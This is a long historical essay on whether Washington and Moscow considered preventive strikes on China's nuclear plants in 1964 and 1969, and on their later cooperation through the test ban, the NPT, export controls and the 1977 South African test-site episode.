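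That December, Rathjens (1964) made a different criticism in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, saying that Johnson had given no weight to how destroying China's plants might affect other countries considering a bomb. This is roughly true of the April study but unfair to Johnson's thinking as a whole. In June he had listed removing India's immediate incentive to build a bomb among the advantages of an attack, and at the September lunch he called the risk of proliferation the strongest argument for attacking. But he doubted that an attack on China would stop countries such as Israel, which had their own reasons to want a bomb.

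Rathjens's argument was stronger for India, whose incentive to build nuclear weapons came largely from China. But it holds only if the delay would have been long enough for India to settle on another course, and neither man showed that it would have been.

Rathjens wrote his paper for Gilpatric's presidential committee on nuclear proliferation. He recommended reconsidering direct action, or at least exploring it with Moscow. Burr and Richelson report that Gilpatric was interested in rolling back China's program but other members opposed the idea, and the paper had no effect on the committee's report.

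LeMay and Johnson had mostly considered what Moscow might do after an attack, but Rathjens also remarked, in a bracketed aside, that Soviet cooperation might help in finding the plants. The Soviet engineers who had worked at Lanzhou could have told the Americans to take the plant there more seriously, even if the engineers did not know how much progress the Chinese had made without them.

### How much delay an attack would have bought

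The expected delay from a strike could have been much shorter than Johnson's four or five years. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 0.6 chance that the United States knew all the vital sites, that there were three of them, and that it had a 0.8 chance of destroying each. Suppose also that China would have lost 4.5 years, the middle of Johnson's range, if all three were destroyed and no time otherwise. The expected delay is then 0.6 × 0.8³ × 4.5, or about 1.4 years. All the inputs except the 4.5 years are invented.

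| Case | Calculation | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.6 × 0.8³ × 4.5 | 1.4 years |
| Soviet information raises the chance of knowing every site to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8³ × 4.5 | 2.1 years |
| A heavier attack raises the chance of destroying each site to 0.95 | 0.6 × 0.95³ × 4.5 | 2.3 years |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.95³ × 4.5 | 3.5 years |

The harshest assumption is that a strike gains nothing unless it destroys every plant. This makes sense if each plant could supply a bomb without the others. If making a bomb requires all the plants, destroying any one of them stops production until China rebuilds it. An attacker who attacks three such plants has a 0.992 chance of destroying at least one.

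China's program combined the two. The uranium route was a chain that passed through Lanzhou, and the plutonium route was separate but years behind. In the autumn of 1963, an attacker who understood this could have concentrated on Lanzhou. A strike on that plant with a 0.8 chance of success would have caused an expected delay of up to 3.6 years, or less if the plutonium reactor at Jiuquan had started up in the meantime.

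The Americans did not understand China's nuclear program because they were expecting a plutonium bomb. Kennedy and Chiang discussed a commando raid on Baotou that would have destroyed a plant making uranium tetrafluoride but left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou standing. Lanzhou did need Baotou's uranium tetrafluoride, which other workers first converted into uranium hexafluoride gas. But Burr and Richelson note that an institute near Beijing produced ten tons of the gas for Lanzhou, though the CIA did not know this at the time. The raid might have slowed later bombs, but it would probably have done little to delay the first.

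An air attack might have succeeded partly by accident. Johnson's list included both Baotou and Lanzhou, presumably Rowen's two key installations. If the Chiefs' plan also covered both, bombers in late 1963 would have hit Lanzhou, the plant that mattered, even though the analysts thought it was unfinished. But a planner short of aircraft would have had good reason to send most of them to Baotou.

By September 1964 it was too late to stop the first test by bombing either plant. Workers at Jiuquan had made the first nuclear components in April and assembled the device in August. If the United States had attacked in September, China could still have tested its bomb in October, and Washington would have faced the reaction that Johnson had warned would follow a half-finished effort.

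### The decision of 15 September 1964

Nobody in Washington knew this when Lyndon Johnson's advisers took up the question again. On 4 September William Bundy, who had moved to the State Department, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a hint would help China prepare for an attack and give it a justification for building the bomb.

On 15 September Rusk, McNamara, McCone and McGeorge Bundy met at the State Department. They preferred to let China test rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." They would consider attacking the plants if the United States and China were already fighting. They also left open a joint approach with Moscow, which could range from a warning to China against testing to "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action." The president approved their recommendations that day.

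Officials who worried this much about losing one reconnaissance plane were unlikely to send bombers. *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964) describes a lunch at which McCone wanted to send a U-2 over Lop Nur. Rusk answered that the exact date of the test was unimportant to him, since he knew the test was inevitable and could think of no political action he would take if he knew the date. The others agreed at first that the photographs were not worth losing a plane, although they approved a different flight plan that afternoon.

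The presidential election, seven weeks away, gave Lyndon Johnson a reason to avoid a crisis. He was running as a peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, a noted hawk. Burr and Richelson doubt that the election decided the question, because Johnson authorized an approach to Moscow anyway, though they admit that he may have expected a refusal. His decision not to attack after winning by a landslide in November is stronger evidence for their view, but it is not conclusive, because China had tested a bomb by then and an attack would have been harder to justify.

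Vietnam probably mattered more. Johnson was willing to fight there, but he did not want a war with China. On 2 November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that the plants would be worth hitting if the United States began heavy bombing of the North. Johnson had refused a strike in peacetime, and he left the plants alone when he escalated the war in 1965, which suggests that fear of fighting China was his most lasting reason.

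The wording of the decision suggests Robert Johnson's influence. Much as he had recommended, the advisers rejected an unprovoked attack but kept open the option of attacking during hostilities. His influence on the president's thinking is less clear. On 1 May Rusk had sent the president a short summary of Robert Johnson's conclusions, but there is no sign that the president read the April study. The study was probably not the only thing that moved the group, since Bundy, who had disliked Robert Johnson's thinking, also took part in the decision.

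The decision did not clearly cover secret operations. At the 17 September lunch, Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, said he had raised the question several times at the White House, where staff had told him to "keep his mouth shut." Komer suspected that several people at the lunch concluded that planning was under way. He suggested to Bundy that if planning was under way, or ought to be, the best cover would be to say the government had decided against it. No evidence has emerged that a raid on the plants came close to happening.

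Moscow's silence better explains why there was no joint attack than why the United States decided against attacking alone. Burr and Richelson write that the Soviet response effectively settled the argument over direct action. But the president had rejected acting alone ten days before Bundy spoke to Dobrynin, so Dobrynin's answer could rule out only a joint attack. Earlier Soviet refusals may have influenced the September meeting, and the advisers were at least willing to consider an unprovoked attack with Moscow, though they would not carry one out alone. They seem to have regarded Soviet agreement as necessary for such an attack. It might not have been enough for the president, who avoided bombing the plants even while fighting a war on China's border.

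## The Soviet approach to Washington in 1969

On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. He was far more direct than McGeorge Bundy had been with Dobrynin, but he held a much lower rank than Bundy, and the Americans could not tell whether anyone in Moscow had told him to ask.

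### The border fighting

Relations between Moscow and Beijing had become much worse since Khrushchev assured Harriman that the Chinese would come round. Chen and Wilson, in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, trace the open confrontation to the months after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. The Soviet Union had also doubled its conventional forces near the Chinese border in three years. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), a summary of a US Pacific Command report, the buildup may have been meant either to guard against Chinese adventures or to prepare for a strike on China's nuclear and missile plants.

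On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers fired on a Soviet patrol at Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River that Russians call Damansky. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, Burr (2001) puts the Soviet dead at about fifty and thinks the Chinese were responding to earlier Soviet provocations. CIA analysts concluded within three weeks that Beijing had triggered the clash, and the historian Yang Kuisong later called it a "well planned" attack. The Soviets retaliated on 15 March. More clashes followed over the next several months, including a particularly bloody one on the Xinjiang border on 13 August.

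China was the weaker country, but State Department analysts suggested in June that it was provoking the Soviet Union to deter an attack. They worried that if Moscow stood firm, Beijing would respond with more provocations and the fighting would spread.

Moscow wanted to negotiate about the border, but Beijing first demanded that it admit the nineteenth-century border agreements were "unequal treaties," like those Western powers had forced on China. The Soviets refused, and for the time being the Chinese would discuss only river navigation.

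### Davydov's question and other soundings

According to the historian Raymond Garthoff, Davydov was a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover. He could have been collecting American opinions, as intelligence officers do, or delivering a threat that his government could disown.

Secretary of State William Rogers sent President Richard Nixon an account of the lunch on 10 September. He thought it unusual mainly because Davydov had argued the case for an attack at such length. He also listed other Soviet remarks that had reached Washington since the spring:

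- In late March or early April, two Soviet visitors to Boston reportedly said that their country would have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal. One was the son-in-law of Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier.
- In June an editor at the newspaper *Izvestia* asked an American diplomat in Moscow how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China, without saying what kind.
- An Italian communist, Rossana Rossanda, claimed that Moscow had asked her party's leaders in July how they would react to a preventive strike on China's missile and nuclear plants.

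Rogers warned against taking Rossanda too literally. He thought a Finnish communist's account might be more accurate. In that account, a Soviet leader said in June that the Soviet Union could deal China a mortal blow, but that doing so would be "un-Leninist" except in extreme self-defense.

Rogers concluded that the remarks in Boston and at the lunch were "curiosities rather than signals." He thought Davydov was too junior to know what Soviet leaders were discussing. A few days before the lunch, congressional interns had asked Davydov what the United States should do in a Sino-Soviet war, so he already had reason to think about the subject. The State Department had asked American embassies to report similar conversations, but by 10 September only the embassy in Rome had replied, and the Soviet diplomat there had not mentioned nuclear plants.

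CIA director Richard Helms told the press on 27 August that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China, according to Michael Gerson's 2010 study for CNA. Two weeks later, Rogers told Nixon that he doubted the Soviets had ordered any systematic canvass. Helms may have had intelligence that Rogers left out, but Helms's statement went further than the evidence Rogers listed could support.

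Two other Soviet officials talked about nuclear war with China that September, though neither is on record as asking about an attack on the plants. The military attaché in Tehran said Moscow "would not hesitate" to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official at the United Nations, told an American diplomat that the Chinese were wrong to think Moscow would hold back its larger nuclear weapons. Shevchenko later defected and, as Burr notes, portrayed himself in his memoirs as much less hawkish. He may have been repeating an official line he did not believe, or his memoirs may have understated how hawkish he had been.

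### Whether Moscow meant to strike

In an estimate of 12 August, American intelligence agencies wrote that the growing Chinese nuclear threat gave Moscow reason to attack China soon rather than wait several years. At a meeting two days later, Nixon noted that China might have its first intercontinental missiles in 1972, though 1975 was more likely. American officials usually called the possible attack "preemptive," though it would have been largely preventive, meant to keep a small nuclear force from growing.

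The agencies saw "some chance" that Moscow would think it could destroy the plants without a long war, but did not consider this likely. Rogers thought the chances of such an attack were well under 50 percent. He wrote that the Soviets could not be sure of destroying all the Chinese bombs and might set off a full-scale war they were not ready for, and that China would probably rebuild with more determination. In 1964, Robert Johnson had made a similar point about rebuilding, but he was considering an attack before China had any bombs.

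Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, told Nixon in September that Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate. Gerson's CNA study similarly describes Soviet policy after March as coercive diplomacy. Moscow kept proposing talks while making increasingly provocative threats, and several times it deliberately hinted at using nuclear weapons, especially against the Chinese plants. Burr also thinks the Soviets used covert threats to get China to negotiate, but he says Davydov's lunch may have been part of that campaign, a test of American reactions to real plans, or both.

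The remarks suggest intimidation more than a planned surprise attack, since a government planning one would hardly discuss it with journalists and foreign communists, some of whom were likely to talk. But the Soviets could have been trying to frighten China while also preparing to attack if that failed. Soviet planning papers might settle the question, but none have appeared in the American collections.

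Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggested a third motive. He told Nixon on 29 September that the Soviets might be trying to give the impression that they were secretly consulting Washington and that Washington would accept Soviet military action. If so, Davydov did not need a favorable answer, because the question itself could damage American relations with Beijing once it leaked.

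The published American documents do not support the Chinese historian Liu Chenshan's account of the crisis. In History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian*, he says that Moscow was on the brink of a nuclear attack and backed down only when Washington warned that it would start a third world war. But at the end of September Kissinger was still asking Nixon for permission to tell diplomats to deplore reports of a Soviet strike, which would be a strangely mild step if Washington had already threatened world war.

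### How Nixon and Kissinger weighed it

Nixon had come into office wanting better relations with China. Within days of his inauguration, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972*, he ordered officials to give "every encouragement" to speculation that he was seeking a rapprochement. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that at a National Security Council meeting on 14 August, four days before Davydov's lunch, Nixon called the Soviet Union more aggressive than China and said it was against American interests to let China be "smashed" in a war. No minutes of the discussion about China have been found, and Nixon's own notes seem to cover only a briefing by Helms, so the account depends on Kissinger.

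Kissinger took Davydov's question more seriously than Rogers did. He wrote in the margin of a staff memorandum that "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly." Burr attributes Kissinger's concern partly to Allen Whiting, who had doubted the CIA's forecast before China's 1964 test. Whiting had left the government, but he briefed Kissinger in mid-August on the Soviet buildup and warned that the Soviets might attack the plants. He also argued that China now needed the United States to balance the Soviet Union.

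The journalist Patrick Tyler argues that Nixon's government was willing to accept a Soviet attack on China in return for Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. A memorandum of 28 August by William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, lends this some support. Hyland wrote that a limited Sino-Soviet war was "by no means a disaster for the US," and that it might bring an early settlement in Vietnam and a "solution" to the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called the memorandum a first-class paper. On 4 September his crisis planning group agreed that if war came, a policy of impartiality would in practice help the Soviets, and that Washington might try to get something in return, perhaps over Vietnam or Korea.

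But Hyland was discussing what to do if the Soviets attacked, and the covering note described his opinion as personal and apparently a minority one. At the same meeting, the planners worried that Moscow might think they were encouraging an attack, and they wanted a clear record that they were not. Kissinger wanted the Chinese to direct their resentment entirely at the Soviet Union for the next decade. The documents show officials thinking about how to benefit from a war, which is much less than the bargain Tyler describes. Burr calls the thesis controversial.

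The planners' remark about impartiality also shows why American acquiescence would have been useful to Moscow. Even if the United States had stayed out of the fighting and continued arms talks as usual, China would have seen it as taking the Soviet side.

In public, the administration tried to avoid that impression. Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson addressed the need to avoid collusion in a speech to political scientists in early September. Academic advisers had earlier urged the department to avoid "any whiff" of it. Later that month, Gromyko told Rogers that he was gratified by official statements that Washington did not want to aggravate the conflict, but that other American actions made Moscow suspicious. He gave no examples of those actions.

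Washington's private response was less firm. Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, met Kissinger on 27 September and asked whether Kissinger thought the Soviets were going to attack China. Kissinger later told Nixon he had replied, "as a historian," that he thought they were considering it. His written record of the meeting leaves out the exchange. If his account to Nixon was complete, he neither approved an attack nor warned against one.

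Two days later Kissinger asked Nixon to authorize the instructions to deplore reports of a Soviet strike. Nixon agreed, and Kissinger apparently passed the request to Richardson on 23 October. Burr could not establish whether the instructions ever went out. By then they may have seemed unnecessary, because the Chinese had agreed to talk.

### Beijing's reaction

Chinese leaders were worried well before Davydov's lunch. In the summer, Zhou Enlai told a Pakistani official that he feared a Soviet "preemptive attack" and that China would respond with a war that would "know no boundaries." The official passed this on to Kissinger. Even so, Gerson argues in the CNA study that Beijing had dismissed the first nuclear threats and ignored offers of talks, and that it took the threats much more seriously after Helms spoke to the press. If Gerson is right, Helms's remarks made the Soviet threats more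 effective, whether or not he intended that.

On 28 August, the day after Helms spoke, the Chinese party's Central Committee ordered border regions to mobilize for war. The timing suggests a connection, but Mao had other reasons to sign the order. State Department analysts noted that it also helped him tighten control over workers and students after years of disorder.

Kosygin was flying home from Hanoi on 11 September and had already reached Soviet Central Asia when he turned back to meet Zhou at Beijing airport. Within a few weeks the two governments agreed to border talks at ambassadorial level. China dropped its demand that Moscow first call the old treaties unequal, and CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched."

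China made no concessions on its nuclear program. On 22 September it carried out its first underground nuclear test, which Kissinger told Nixon was a sign of technical progress, according to the State Department. Soviet threats may have brought China into talks, but the talks were about the border, and there is no sign in the American documents that Moscow asked for limits on Chinese weapons.

China was also making tentative approaches to Washington, often while voicing new alarm about the Soviets. In the autumn Nixon withdrew a destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait and told Beijing so through Pakistan. By 19 December Kissinger had learned that China had responded by releasing two Americans held after their yacht went astray.

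### What had changed since 1963

Kennedy had thought the Chinese more reckless than the Soviets, but Nixon thought the reverse, if Kissinger reported him correctly. Nixon did not expect friendship with China soon. He told his ambassador to Poland on 9 September that Asian countries feared a Soviet-American deal against China, because it might make the Soviets strong enough to control Chinese policy. Washington therefore had a strategic reason to want China to survive. Moscow understood this, and the CIA's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement* describes Soviet anxiety that American gestures toward China would turn Chinese strength further against the Soviet Union.

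These changes alter most of the terms in the rough calculation of Moscow's interests. Delaying China's program mattered more in 1969 because Moscow now feared Chinese missiles, and an attack would lose it less standing among communists who could already see the two countries fighting. If delay is now worth 7, the loss of standing is 2 and the other invented numbers stay the same, the result is 7 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4, which favors an attack. But China could now retaliate with nuclear bombs, and its army was already fighting on the border. Raising the chance of war from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the result to −0.6, even before allowing for a more destructive war. Washington's main loss would have been its opening to Beijing, and its compensation would have been Soviet help in Vietnam.

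Each power seems to have sought the other's consent when its own fear of China was greatest. According to one adviser, quoted by Burr and Richelson, Kennedy thought a Chinese test would likely be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s." Khrushchev was telling Americans at the time that a test hardly mattered. By 1969 Soviet officials were openly alarmed, while Washington had lived with the Chinese bomb for five years. An American policy study that year noted that China had not used its weapons to threaten its Asian neighbors directly.

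The Sino-Soviet split made the Soviets more willing to attack China, but it also made China more useful to the United States, so American interest in a joint effort against China's nuclear program fell as Soviet interest rose. The Americans had become alarmed earlier, even though China could threaten Soviet territory years before it could hit the United States, because much of their fear was about prestige and influence in Asia.

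This inference rests on two approaches, both about China, and the second may have been a bluff. If Davydov asked his question mainly to frighten Beijing, Moscow may never have wanted American consent, and the 1969 episode shows only that Washington was unlikely to give it.

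## The controls on which the two powers did cooperate

Moscow would not discuss attacking China's nuclear plants, but between 1963 and 1977 it worked with Washington on two treaties, a group to control nuclear exports and an effort to prevent a South African nuclear test. This cooperation did not stop China, but it worked better against countries that depended on one of the two powers, above all West Germany.

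The two powers began with rules that any country could accept. A government can sign a general treaty more easily than it can give in to a demand aimed at it alone, and everyone can see if it refuses to sign. But a treaty binds only its members, so each superpower also had to press its own allies to join. Inspectors had to check civilian plants, because a reactor built to make electricity also makes plutonium. The countries that sold nuclear equipment could agree to withhold it, which restrained even governments that had not joined the treaty.

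### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The treaty of August 1963 had no inspectors or export controls, but it made it harder for any country that signed to develop a bomb. It mattered most in Germany. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in seeing an unwritten bargain behind it. If Moscow left West Berlin alone, West Germany would have less reason to want nuclear weapons, and West Germany would be wise not to build any if it wanted West Berlin to stay safe. Washington also agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, and West Germany would have put that protection at risk by starting a weapons program.

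Scholars still dispute whether West Germany wanted a bomb, so it is hard to say how much this cooperation prevented. But both superpowers took the danger of a West German attempt seriously. Rusk had remarked that the Soviets might treat a move toward an independent West German nuclear force as a reason for war.

On 7 August, two days after the treaty was signed, China's ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, attacked it in a meeting with his American counterpart, John Cabot, part of long-running talks between their governments. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), Wang called the treaty a "dirty fraud" and said the nuclear powers could use it to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly." He argued that it let the United States keep making weapons and testing them underground while denying threatened countries the means to protect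 themselves.

Wang had a point about underground testing. Cameron reports that McNamara told the Senate the ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground than the Soviet Union. The treaty did not limit existing arsenals, and McNamara privately urged West Germany's chancellor to join the United States in expanding their forces under it.

Wang's alternative was not very practical. He gave Cabot a draft announcement proposing a nuclear-free zone in Asia and the Pacific that would include China, Japan and both superpowers. The United States would also withdraw its bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. Taken literally, the zone would have ended China's weapons program, which was fourteen months from its first test. Cabot did not mention the program in his telegram.

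China and France did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty also allowed underground tests. Harriman had assured Khrushchev that a new nuclear power would need atmospheric tests, but India, which signed the treaty in 1963, exploded its first device underground in 1974 without violating the treaty.

### From the Gromyko talks to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

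A ban on the weapons themselves took longer. As Gibbons (2021) notes, Ireland and other countries had been calling for one since the 1950s, but the two superpowers began drafting it only in the mid-1960s. When Rusk and Kennedy talked to Gromyko in October 1963, the multilateral force was still an obstacle to agreement.

China's test in October 1964 changed the American position more than anything Gromyko had said. Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, who had left the Pentagon earlier that year, to review policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of what follows about its work comes from a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on *Stopping the Bomb*, Nicholas Miller's history of American nonproliferation policy. At the opening meeting, Gilpatric said that some in the government wondered whether proliferation was inevitable. The committee concluded that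 the United States could stop it, but only with Soviet help.

The committee worried that nuclear weapons would spread from one country to the next, starting in Asia. China had shown that a poor country could build a bomb, and India was the most likely to follow. In 1963 American intelligence agencies had judged that India probably would not start a weapons program in response to a Chinese test. After the test, they put the chances that it would at better than even. Cameron writes that the committee also feared a bomb in Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic. The committee thought it "unrealistic to hope that Germany and other European countries" would hold back if such countries went ahead.

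The committee reported in January 1965, but Johnson was slow to drop the multilateral force, and Moscow was slow to accept anything short of a public burial. According to Cameron, they compromised only in the second half of 1966, after China had tested more weapons and there was further evidence that India was moving toward one. Each side gave up something:

- The United States let the plan for a jointly run fleet die. West Germany instead got a permanent seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, where NATO members discuss nuclear policy but own no weapons together.
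- The Soviet Union stopped insisting that Washington disavow the fleet in public. It also stopped pressing for treaty language against an existing NATO practice, in which allied crews trained to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime while the Americans kept control of them.

The two powers could then agree on the central articles. Under Article I, nuclear states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive or make any. The drafters kept both articles vague enough for NATO's wartime arrangements to continue.

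Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for nuclear material diverted from civilian use. It also bars all members from exporting fissile material, or equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under inspection. The inspectors could check only what a government declared, so a secret plant might escape them.

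Non-nuclear states were also promised peaceful nuclear technology and progress toward disarmament, but Cameron thinks neither promise was worth much. Members could still sell civilian technology to countries outside the treaty, and the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament measures but did not have to conclude any. He follows the scholar Matthew Harries, who thinks enough countries signed mainly because they would be safer if their neighbors signed too.

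The treaty came into force in 1970. It brought in West Germany, though Bonn did not ratify it until 1975. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil, South Africa, France and China refused to sign. Miller points out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa started weapons programs between 1970 and 1976. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence," which seems fair for countries that were determined to get a bomb. The treaty constrained West Germany much more, because it had American troops on its soil and its main adversary was watching for any breach.

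### The suppliers' group

India's 1974 test exposed a weakness in controls on nuclear trade. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so it had no duty under the treaty to accept inspection of all its nuclear plants. A supplier that insisted on strict conditions would also lose the order to a less careful competitor.

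In 1975 seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. The United States and the Soviet Union both took part, along with Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany. They drew up a list of items that they would export only under inspection. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel. France accepted these limits although it had not joined the NPT. The meetings developed into the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

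Exports of the most dangerous technology fell. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Miller lists seven countries that received enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980: Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. He finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer after that. But the suppliers' group does not deserve all the credit, because the United States was also threatening sanctions in these years and intervened directly to stop or limit transfers to South Korea and Taiwan.

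The controls did not stop Pakistan. It obtained enrichment designs from a plant in the Netherlands and bought parts from private European firms, so it did not need a government to sell it a complete plant. American officials also came to believe that China, which did not join the group until 2004, had given Pakistan a bomb design.

Miller doubts that export controls achieve much unless someone punishes violations. His evidence is that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s, while several other countries have. He argues that all the main suppliers followed the same rules, so the rules alone should have held back both kinds of country equally. This is a good argument about who starts a program but a weaker one about how long a program takes, since a country that has to buy parts in secret may get its bomb years later than it otherwise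 would.

### South Africa, August 1977

The two powers came closest to joint enforcement against a particular country over a nuclear test site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert in northern South Africa. A Soviet satellite photographed the site, where engineers had drilled two 750-foot shafts for underground explosions. In early August 1977, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter and asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that he sent a similar letter to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, on 8 August.

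In a draft reply published by the National Security Archive, Carter says he has no evidence that South Africa is preparing a nuclear test. He asks Brezhnev for the coordinates, size and layout of the suspected site so that the United States can judge for itself. He also says he has instructed his representative to question the South Africans and urge them again to join the NPT.

Within days, American intelligence confirmed that the site looked suitable for an underground test. In a message sent through the State Department (1977), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the French foreign minister that the Soviet claims deserved the "utmost seriousness." He added that the United States and France had a special responsibility as South Africa's two most important nuclear suppliers. The Soviet Union, which had found the site, had no nuclear trade with South Africa that it could threaten to cut off.

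Carter warned Pretoria that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for its relations with the United States, and Vance (1977) set out the American evidence in *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*. Washington wanted to send a technical team to the site by 21 August. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) shows that it backed away from this plan on 19 August because it feared the South Africans would become more resistant. It would accept their word for the time being if they gave the right assurances.

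In the Wilson Center's *Cable from South African Embassy in the US* (1977), a collection entry on the Soviet charge, South Africa's foreign ministry gives assurances that the country has no intention of developing a weapon and will carry out no nuclear explosive testing "of any kind." Carter also called publicly for international inspection of the country's nuclear program, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977), but he did not get it.

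No test took place at the site. The pressure probably prevented one, since South Africa had drilled the shafts and then left them unused, but it is unclear how close the country had been to testing. The State Department (1977) judged on 22 August that a test was not imminent, but also found that South Africa was likely engaged in a nuclear explosives program and was further along than Washington had realized. It also noted an enrichment plant outside international inspection that could produce bomb-grade uranium.

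Washington therefore accepted South Africa's denial, though its own analysts had good reason to doubt it. It wanted Pretoria's help in ending the war in Rhodesia, and it might have lost what influence it had over South Africa's nuclear program if it had cut off nuclear trade. The two superpowers had stopped a test that satellites could detect, but they left the enrichment plant alone, and South Africa kept producing the uranium that made its bombs possible. In 1993 it disclosed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

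### The theory of superpower collusion

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general explanation of this cooperation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They combined two older views of the NPT: that it is a bargain most countries joined willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear states, and that it is a cartel the superpowers forced on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needed both elements. The superpowers had to coerce the few countries that wanted a bomb whatever others did, and they could manage this only because most countries complied without coercion.

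The theory also explains why one superpower could not do this alone. If Washington let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would let its own friends have it, and both would lose influence over the countries they had armed. In a simplified version of the problem, much cruder than the article's model, each superpower chooses whether to restrain its friends or arm them. Suppose a superpower that arms a friend takes 3 points from its rival but loses 1 point of its own because it has less influence over the friend. In each cell below, Washington's result comes first.

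| | Moscow restrains its friends | Moscow arms its friends |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restrains its friends | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| Washington arms its friends | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

With these invented numbers, each superpower does better by arming its friends whatever the other does, and both end up at −1. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but each has to believe the other will stick to it. If the loss of influence rises from 1 to 4, being the only one to arm a friend yields −1, so neither superpower wants to do it.

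Coe and Vaynman think something like this happened in the 1960s, when France defied Washington and China defied Moscow. The superpowers had seen advantages in arming selected friends, but they learned that a nuclear-armed ally could defy them. In the simplified version, a large enough loss would make each superpower restrain its own friends without any agreement. They would still need an agreement to deal with more independent countries, since a government under pressure from one superpower could otherwise turn to the other for help.

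In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier reasons similarly but places the dilemma between pairs of local rivals, each of which wants a bomb in case the other gets one. He argues that the superpowers can design a mix of threats and bribes to keep such rivals from arming.

Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that both superpowers will press countries that refuse to join the NPT or seem to be violating it, and that neither will help a country seeking a bomb. They found support for this in a data set of superpower reactions. South Africa in 1977 fits the theory well, because Moscow warned Carter when it could have kept its photographs secret and waited for a test that would embarrass the West.

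### The hard cases

Israel fits only half of Coe and Vaynman's theory. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for nuclear help, which is the kind of reaction they describe. Egypt never got a bomb from Moscow. But American pressure on Israel failed, and Nixon settled for an understanding with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Israel would neither test a weapon nor openly declare one. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) includes several scholars' views of such deals. In the article under review, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller see them as a way to limit the damage and so as part of nonproliferation policy. The historian Leopoldo Nuti sees Washington putting Cold War needs first.

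India is harder for the theory to explain, because there the lenient superpower was the Soviet Union. Nuti draws on the historian Balazs Szalontai. In 1967 and 1968, Moscow resented Indian criticism of the NPT because it might encourage West Germany to object too. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said outright that the treaty was "directed against" West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India could help balance China. The Soviets joined the suppliers' group the next year, which helped make another case like India's less likely while sparing India.

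Washington treated Pakistan similarly. The United States opposed Pakistan's nuclear program in the 1970s, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, recalled the American position as "we will now set that aside for the time being." In 1963 Kennedy had sought Soviet acquiescence in a preventive strike on China's nuclear program and got none. Two decades later, when the superpowers were no longer colluding, Moscow was apparently willing to tolerate an attack by India, a friendly country, on the nuclear plants of Pakistan, a partner of the United States.

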